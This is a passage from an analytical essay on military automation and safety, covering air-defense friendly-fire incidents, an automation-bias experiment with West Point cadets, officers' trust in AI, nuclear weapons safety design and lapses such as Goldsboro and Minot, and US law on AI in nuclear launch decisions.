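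In the Navy, several qualified sailors and officers help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the ship's automatic modes are on. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning. That is a healthier attitude toward machines, but the same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct IFF reply, which left a friendly aircraft unprotected if it didn't reply.

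The comparison is suggestive but cannot show which approach is safer. The manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. The services also faced different threats. A Patriot crew defending against ballistic missiles has less time than a ship's crew usually has against aircraft, so it has to rely on automation to some extent. The Army's trust in its software contributed to three deaths, and the *Vincennes* killed 290 people despite the Navy's emphasis on human judgment.

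Both services made changes, though the Pentagon disciplined nobody over the *Vincennes* shootdown. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests for combat readiness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also wanted the officers in charge of air defense to confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, before the captain acted on them.

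The Army's response was more mixed. Hawley thinks its most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight before firing, began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them how to question the computer's classifications. Right after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, went further and took away their authority to fire even in self-defense. Crews may have no time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but people could have died if Iraq had had more to launch.

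Other changes were inadequate. As of 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, and its personnel system still moved operators to new jobs before they became truly proficient. When operational tests departed from their scripts, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003. Hawley doubts that training can ever fully prevent such mistakes, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. A general who asked for help after the fratricides described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

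### The *Gettysburg*

The Navy repeated several of these failures in the Red Sea. Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

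The carrier group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crews expected. Commanders switched some returning strike aircraft to air defense, which surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours earlier that night. Sailors on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They labeled the two jets "unknown" and then took them for cruise missiles. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

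The IFF system was faulty again. It had failed repeatedly during the deployment, yet the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having problems too. Navy officers told reporters that Aegis ships generally had the IFF problem and other software faults. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting them since the shootdown.

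The crew had also had little practice with the ships and aircraft around it. The *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. One official complained that an earlier joint exercise had lasted just two days, which left no time to try another way when something did not work. High-reliability researchers consider this kind of practice essential, and peacetime carriers get it, but the demands of a real war had left too little time for it.

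Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent," a far harsher verdict than Rogers received in 1988, but they also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. The Navy removed the captain about a month after the incident. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from faulty equipment and limited practice, an unusual admission that is to the Navy's credit. By contrast, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but leaves out the software. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

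The *Gettysburg* case supports Ding's point that contractors' software deserves as much scrutiny as crews do. It also suggests that a service can get software fixed quickly once it is embarrassed enough to pay for the work. In 2005 the Defense Science Board described the puzzle of a known identification fault that nobody repairs until it has killed or nearly killed someone, and that problem persisted.

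### Losses in the 2026 war with Iran

On March 2, 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, which suggested a ground battery, but later reports, including a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by TWZ, pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ noted that damage to one of the jets was consistent with that account. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* added that the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones, though American officials had not confirmed this.

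Three Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*), though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

On December 4, after Iran had launched drones and missiles toward ships and American forces, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to a preliminary finding. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. A full investigation is under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

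Central Command's statement mentioned "another US aircraft" but did not give its type. If that finding and the reports about Kuwait are correct, other aircraft brought down all four jets, and neither incident was a failure of a system like Aegis or Patriot. Aircrews also rely on radar, IFF and shared data, so software may have contributed, but there is no public evidence of that yet. On December 6 the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

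## How soldiers and officers respond to machine advice

The air-defense accidents are a few cases that ended badly, so they can't show how often military users follow a machine's wrong advice. An experiment can, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can give similar ones to soldiers and civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) describe such an experiment with cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, which they call the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. This is probably the best direct evidence that military users are careful with AI, although the comparison has some serious weaknesses.

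### A task borrowed from a civilian survey

The West Point researchers reused a task from a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In the task, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023), participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and got feedback on each answer.

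Participants then saw ten more pictures, with parts of the aircraft obscured and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After answering, they usually received advice from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The instructions described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In about one trial in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

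After receiving advice, people changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

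The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. The participants could also barely tell the aircraft apart. They averaged 2.65 right out of 5 practice pictures, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

The West Point experiment suggests that military personnel and the public differ on this task. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect a difference, so they argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel.

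### What the cadets did

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered them a tiny amount of course credit for taking part in the experiment, which 236 completed. The researchers compared these 236 with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

It was not obvious beforehand which group would do better. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand decisions over to software. But cadets also study military technology and know that they may one day depend on it in combat.

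| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer (base not stated) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| The same, when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| The same, when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed their answer, as a share of trials with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
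| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials where it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians did. A well-tested adviser got the cadets to change their answers nearly twice as often as one still in testing, but the adviser's testing status barely affected the civilians. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to either group.

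The article gives two sets of switching rates. The higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, count only the trials in which participants received advice. Kahn and colleagues do not state what the lower rates are percentages of. Including the trials without advice would reduce the higher rates only to about 12 and 20 percent, so it can't fully explain the difference between the two sets. The gap between cadets and civilians is similar in both sets, which makes the comparison between the groups more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

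The rates for following wrong advice come from the five easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials and civilians in 143 of 1,592, but these totals include trials in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The researchers estimate from their model that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made so few errors.

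The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative, and they reveal little about whether soldiers distrust good software. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups turned down good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that the cadets' education had not reduced their algorithm aversion. But the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would apparently count as having rejected the advice. If about half the advice was right, both groups "rejected" roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe unless most of those people had already given the same answer.

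### Why the cadets may have done better

The cadets were better at recognizing aircraft, getting 77 percent of the practice pictures right compared with 52 percent for the civilians, so they had good reason to stand by their first answers. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

In one respect, though, the cadets' skill makes their result more impressive. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, since the others already agree with it. If the cadets were also right more often in the main task, they had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less often.

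Of the possible explanations for the gap between cadets and civilians, AI education matters most for policy. The cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge, and West Point had made people and machines its academic theme that year. But once the model accounted for whether someone was a cadet or a civilian, a stronger background in AI had no detectable effect on errors. The model assumed a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country study. Military training in general, West Point's selection of students, or greater effort might explain the gap equally well.

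Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove training made the difference.

The three years between the surveys are another problem, because AI chatbots became common in that time. The researchers reply that recognizing an aircraft is the same task in any year, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is sound, but people's willingness to accept a machine's advice may well have changed. A further problem is that the civilians came from nine countries. Testing American students and cadets in the same month would remove both problems at little cost.

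### What a "tested" label is worth

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the tested adviser as a sign of good calibration, meaning that their trust matched what the adviser deserved. A simple model shows when that would be true. Suppose a soldier is right with probability *p* and an adviser with probability *a*, they make their mistakes independently, and an aircraft can only be friendly or hostile. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the adviser are

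*a*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *a*)

These odds favor the adviser whenever *a* is greater than *p*. A cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, because the adviser is right in about 73 percent of their disagreements. If the adviser is right only 60 percent of the time, that figure falls to 31 percent, and the cadet should keep their own answer.

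A soldier needs to know how accurate an adviser is, and a label helps only if it conveys that. In the experiment, the label had no bearing on accuracy, because chance decided whether the advice was right. The cadets couldn't have known this, and they were sensible to give more weight to an adviser labeled as tested. But their behavior shows that they respond to a claim of testing, not that they can recognize a reliable system.

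The claim was also vague, because an adviser that has "undergone extensive testing" may not have passed. The Pentagon's independent testers often conclude that a weapon they have tested is not effective.

A unit that always defers to software with a good test record will be exactly as accurate as the software. Suppose the soldiers alone are right 77 percent of the time. If the software is right 95 percent of the time in the field, as it was in tests, deferring to it makes the unit much more accurate. But if the software was tested in clear desert air and is right only 60 percent of the time in the snow where the unit is fighting, deferring makes the unit less accurate than it would be alone. Soldiers' greater trust in tested systems therefore helps when the testing is sound, but makes them more vulnerable when a service cuts its testers or replaces a model before testing is finished.

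### Conditions the experiment left out

The cadets faced no danger or fatigue, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The survey took 12 minutes, and its time limit of several seconds reproduced only a little of the pressure of a night of missile attacks. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders who receive information quickly from a machine assume that it has already been checked.

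Having to commit to an answer before seeing any advice probably also helped the cadets. An officer using targeting software may see the recommendation first and never form an independent view. A service could require officers to record their own judgment first, as the experiment did, but this would take up time that the software is often meant to save.

The advice was also wrong far more often than a useful product's would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Ten trials with unreliable advice can't show how an officer would behave after 500 correct recommendations in a row. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a threat because the machine gave no alert.

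Findings from cadets may not apply to commanders. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows what better training could achieve. Even well-trained officers may have little freedom to use their judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that a service's standard procedures can instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than they should. The Army did roughly this with its Patriot crews before 2003.

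Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but that armed forces could manage AI better than companies do because they can train their users and set rules for them. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle more dependably than they can. Their manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" while watching closely. Nearly complete trust is the cautious choice here, and the Navy can justify it because a launch is a narrow, repeated task, unlike most uses of targeting software.

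### What officers say they trust

Surveys have reached more senior people, although they measure opinions instead of behavior. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their future generals and admirals. The sample of nearly 100 officers does not represent the US military as a whole (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*). Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a war against a major power and rated how much they trusted it.

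Lushenko (2026) found in *AI, trust, and the war room* that the number of civilians killed had the largest effect on officers' trust in AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower when the technology killed the most civilians than when it killed at most two. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers trusted AI more when American or international rules governed it. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

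These answers are cautious, and the concern for civilians is some evidence that officers care about more than whether a weapon works. But such concern is easy to express in a survey. The officers also knew how precise each imaginary system was and how many people it would kill. Real commanders have to rely on testers and intelligence staff for estimates of both, which may be wrong.

In November 2023 Lushenko put similar questions to a younger group, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This fits poorly with the finding that West Point cadets were discerning. But both findings could be right, because the two groups of cadets train differently and rating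 an imaginary weapon is a different task from identifying an aircraft.

Lushenko has also studied cadets' attitudes with Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, the two discuss "minotaur" teams, in which AI directs people, with Henschke. Lushenko says the research found that cadets can be trained to trust such arrangements. If so, training can increase trust as well as sharpen judgment, and a service that wants its AI used quickly may prefer to increase trust. Sparrow adds that people who grew up with a technology don't necessarily understand it well and may be less critical of it than they should be.

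Lushenko also says that senior officers have learned to support systems they do not trust, because military leaders consider AI decisive for staying ahead of an enemy. The skepticism found in the War College survey may therefore do little to slow adoption.

Research outside the United States is also mostly about attitudes. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) draws on a survey of Australian cadets, and Lushenko cites a study of senior British officers whose views depended on much the same factors as the Americans' did. No published experiment like the one at West Point seems to have tested serving commanders with the software they actually use. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armed forces should judge how well people and AI work together under uncertainty, as well as how reliable the model is. To do that, they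 would have to run realistic exercises in which working staffs receive some recommendations known to be wrong, and count how many the staffs accept.

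## Nuclear weapons safety rules and their lapses

One person's lapse in judgment with a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, so nuclear forces try to depend as little as possible on any individual's judgment. Their rules and devices, known together as nuclear surety, are probably the strictest safeguards that armed forces have, so the case for military caution should be strongest here.

A nuclear weapon is supposed to work every time the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Engineers call this the "always/never" problem. The two aims conflict because any device that prevents an accident is also one more part that can break and leave the weapon a dud. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that in the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the safety engineering in American nuclear weapons, wanted an extra safety device on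 missile warheads. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

### People, locks and barriers

The two-person rule requires two trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. American bomber crews already had a "Two-Man Policy" by 1959. The rule works well against one careless or unstable person, but is much weaker against a mistake that both people share, for instance because they have read the same incorrect form.

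Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links. The crew can't arm the weapon without a code that higher command releases only with an order to use it, so a thief or a rogue crew couldn't use it. The services screen for medical, psychological and disciplinary problems in everyone who handles the weapons, and commanders can suspend a person's certification at any time.

None of these measures would help much if an aircraft carrying a bomb caught fire. This mattered less with early weapons, because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed weapons with the material already inside. These were quicker to use, but only switches and similar parts kept electricity away from the detonators.

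About a decade later, Sandia engineers began testing how those parts behaved in accidents, and the results shocked them. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and switches closed on impact. The engineers collected the charred parts in a "burned board room" to show visiting defense officials.

Engineers then developed a design that doesn't require anyone to predict the exact accident. Metal barriers surround the parts needed for detonation and keep out stray electricity. The arming signal can pass only through a "strong link", a mechanical switch that opens the path when it receives one complex pattern. An accident is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. The weapon doesn't contain the right pattern until the crew deliberately arms it. A hot enough fire can destroy any barrier, so the design also includes a "weak link", a part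 essential to detonation that melts well before the barriers do, which disables the bomb.

### One in a billion, and one in a million

Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the American standard in 1968. It limits the chance that a faulty component will detonate a weapon before the weapon receives its first arming signal:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance may be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
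- In an accident, such as a crash or fire, it may be no more than one in a million per accident.

An earlier Pentagon study had suggested far looser limits because it assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. For atomic bombs, it proposed a maximum of one accidental explosion in 125 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one explosion in 50 years is about one in three.

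Nobody could prove Walske's numbers by counting successes, since that would take about three million accidents without a detonation. Engineers instead multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If each of two barriers fails in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of accidents. A third such barrier brings the figure to one in a billion.

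The multiplication is valid only if nothing can defeat the barriers together. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 produces a fire that disables both. The combined failure rate is then

1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000)

or about 1 in 9,900, which is roughly a hundred times the permitted risk. Adding a third barrier that the same fire would also disable hardly changes the result. Most of the risk comes from the shared cause, so the engineers' effort is better spent on finding shared causes than on adding barriers. The weak link is a clever answer to one of them, because it makes the fire itself disarm the bomb.

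The standard covers component failures before arming begins, but not a mistaken launch order or a false warning that leads to one.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) uses Sandia's analysis of the wreckage to reconstruct what happened to each bomb.

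The bombs had safing pins, which blocked the arming process until the crew pulled them out with lanyards. As the aircraft broke up, it tugged the lanyards and pulled out the pins, including, on one bomb, those on the generator that supplied its electric power. That bomb's parachute opened as it would in a real attack, and the bomb landed nearly intact after going through most of the steps toward detonation. It didn't explode because the arming switch, which the crew controlled from inside the aircraft, was still in the "safe" position.

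The other bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The bomb broke up when it hit the ground. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts. This bomb was not close to detonating, but it showed that a crash could move the type of switch that had saved the first one.

In a 1969 memo, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed. Jones added that weapons had flown on other occasions with that switch enabled, because of shorted wires or human error.

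The switch did what it was supposed to do, and designers include four safeguards so that one will hold if the others fail. But the other three were not independent of one another. They relied on events that normally occur only when a crew drops a bomb on purpose, and the breakup of the aircraft reproduced those events all at once.

The response was slow. As Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out, the Pentagon kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock for another seven years. It stopped in 1968, after two more crashes spread radioactive material in Spain and Greenland. In the mid-1970s, Sandia could not calculate how unsafe some older weapons would be in an accident, and it identified four types that needed urgent attention. Senior officials at first preferred to study the problem further, since no bomb had ever gone off by accident. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in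 principle in 1979. According to Weaver, only half of the stockpile had the new safety design in 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended it.

So the most impressive safeguard in this record came mainly from engineers at a civilian laboratory, who often had to push the armed services to accept it. (Weaver works at Sandia and may tell the story in its favor, but he also blames the laboratories for resisting expensive refits.)

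### Minot, 2007

The Minot incident was a failure of procedure rather than design. In August 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, after removing their nuclear warheads. A B-52 was due to carry twelve of them on August 30, with six on a pylon under each wing.

Shortly before the flight, the maintenance squadron at Minot replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiring. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the squadron changed the movement plan but not the documents crews used in their daily work, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had removed that pylon's six warheads, and a missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without.

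Several groups should still have caught the mistake. The table combines the board's account with the one in DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.

| Required check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The crew opening the storage building verifies every missile inside, which takes about 45 minutes | The crew did not verify them properly |
| The towing crew inspects the missiles before moving them | The trailer was already being hitched up during the first check, and the towing crew did not inspect the missiles |
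| The control center looks up the pylons in a database | It did not verify their status |
| The aircraft's crew chief verifies the missiles before accepting them | The crew chief did not follow the procedure |
| The B-52's navigator checks both pylons | The navigator checked only the right wing, where the missiles were harmless |

The bomber flew more than 1,400 miles with six live warheads under its left wing, each about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, it then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until a crew there followed the correct procedure and found the warheads. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) hearing, said that nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours.

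The checks at Minot all failed for the same reason. Everyone believed that the missiles were empty and probably assumed that somebody else had checked. The rules had also become weaker. Crews had once signed for each weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands, but the Air Force had dropped that step for bomber weapons. Minot had once marked harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Some airmen didn't think that "verify" meant looking at the missile.

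Air Force generals told the Senate that there had never been an unsafe condition, because American airmen had always had custody of the weapons. They were partly right, since the warheads' built-in protection worked whether or not anyone knew the warheads were there, which is a great advantage of physical safeguards. But as Levin pointed out, a crew in trouble might have jettisoned the missiles without knowing that they contained plutonium.

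### Taiwan, and what the inquiries found

A year before Minot, the Air Force's supply system mistakenly sent Taiwan fuzes for intercontinental missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The fuzes contained no nuclear material, but the United States did not realize its mistake until 2008.

The inquiries into these incidents blamed more than the airmen involved. In 1990, a four-star general led an Air Force command devoted to nuclear forces. The Defense Science Board found that by 2007, the most senior people working on nuclear weapons every day in most headquarters were colonels or mid-level civil servants. B-52 crews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. Inspections had also shrunk, and some required a base to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the board's inquiry, told senators that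 inspections no longer really demonstrated readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Most of the changes had been reasonable individually. The Cold War had ended, the arsenal was much smaller, and the bombers were busy in conventional wars. The board objected to the changes' cumulative effect, and to the Pentagon having done little about credible warnings it had received for at least a decade. The Navy and the crews of land-based missiles had stayed much more focused than the bomber force. The end of the Cold War affected all three, so it is harder to blame that alone.

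Defense Secretary Robert Gates also appointed the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. Its *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force* (2008) described an "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission. The task force wanted a single command responsible for all of the service's nuclear forces, and supported a new system for tracking nuclear-related parts throughout their lives. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objects that the group drifted from fixing the problems into promoting nuclear weapons. The objection has some merit, because Gates had asked for advice on the credibility of the deterrent as well as on safe handling. But the narrower findings about skipped checks and weak inspections don't depend on how important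 nuclear weapons are.

The Air Force removed seven leaders over the Minot incident and temporarily decertified 90 people. In 2009 it put its bombers and land-based missiles under a new Global Strike Command. A Defense Science Board review, which Kristensen describes in *Defense Science Board*, found progress three and a half years after Minot, but serious problems remained. The board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, since the effort to correct earlier, inadequate inspections had apparently become a burden.

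### A good record or a lucky one

In about eighty years, no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authorization, even though American weapons have been in crashes, fires and a missile silo explosion. This is an impressive record for weapons that armed forces have handled every day, and supporters of military safeguards can fairly cite it.

Scott Sagan argues in his study of Cold War near misses that the forces came closer to disaster than their safety claims implied, and avoided it partly by luck. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who obtained Jones's memo, takes the same view in *Command and Control* (2013). The accident record alone can't refute them. If 30 accidents involved sealed weapons and none caused a nuclear explosion, for example, they would rule out only a risk above about 1 in 10 per accident, by the usual 95 percent convention. Accidents before the late 1950s are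 even weaker evidence, because many of those bombs didn't have their nuclear material inside.

The two readings fit different periods. In the 1960s, when the sealed weapons had weak protection and were constantly in the air, luck probably mattered a good deal. Confidence in today's weapons rests mainly on tests and the physics of the barriers, which are much better evidence than the absence of an explosion. Weaver reports that most participants in a 2012 workshop on nuclear weapons were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads and worried more about command and control and cyberattacks.

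Real accidents have barely tested the newer designs, however, since the last one that Weaver lists was in 1980. The military deserves some credit for this, because it ended the airborne alert, the most dangerous routine in the system, even though doing so somewhat reduced readiness. It showed this restraint only after three crashes.

### What could transfer to AI

Nuclear surety is in some ways easier than controlling software, because there are only a few thousand American warheads, each has a serial number, and a new type has usually taken 10 to 15 years to develop. However, the defense act for fiscal 2026 created a program to develop new or modified weapons in five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* By contrast, a supplier can copy an AI model to a thousand computers in an afternoon and replace it a month later.

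Copying also undermines the multiplication, because two copies of the same model at two headquarters are not independent safeguards. A picture that misleads one will mislead the other. Two different models are better, but they may still make many of the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data. Their independence is also hard to measure, because the cases that matter are those in which both fail, and these are rare.

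A warhead, like an aircraft approaching a carrier, also has an obvious safe state. Missile-warning software has no such state, because staying silent may mean missing an attack and sounding an alarm may help start a war.

The strong link is probably the most useful idea to borrow. An AI system that plans an attack should not hold the code to carry it out, just as a bomb does not contain its own arming signal. A drone could have a physical switch between its computer and its explosive that no software update could bypass. These barriers would work even if nobody understood the model. But they would not stop a person who enters the code because the model has produced a convincing but false account of what is happening.

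The Minot incident suggests a more modest measure, a signed record of which version of an AI model each unit has. Checking that record should be easier for software than for missiles, because a computer can compare a model's digital fingerprint with the approved one in seconds. Somebody still has to make sure that units run the comparison and act on a mismatch.

### Law and policy on launch decisions

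Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, according to the text quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connects the provision to President Biden's agreement with Chinese President Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

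Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, welcomes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorization stays with humans. That probably overstates its effect. Congress titled the section "Sense of Congress", as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* records, and wrote that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards. The quoted wording states a policy but sets no test that a system must pass.

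According to Encode, the policy also allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision.

What informs the decision matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. Warning software detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. When it sounds an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

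(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001)

or about 1 percent. A president who trusted the software because it catches 99 percent of attacks could be badly misled, and every launch would still involve positive human action. The protection has to come from independent sensors, and from officers who know how often the alarm is false.

Congress may soon adopt a firmer rule. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had only cleared the committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House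 and Senate*).

Even an absolute ban on machine launch decisions would address the less likely danger, since no nuclear power has much reason to give machines that decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards through cooperative agreements. A U.S. law could require that no warning reach the president based on one model alone, and that officers regularly practice with false alarms they don't know are false.

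## Rules of engagement and limits on civilian harm

The rules on whom troops may attack and how many civilians they may put at risk are orders, which a commander can change within hours. Nuclear safety, by contrast, relies partly on physical barriers that nobody can remove quickly. The rules may also be the last chance to catch a bad recommendation from targeting software.

### How officers approve a planned strike

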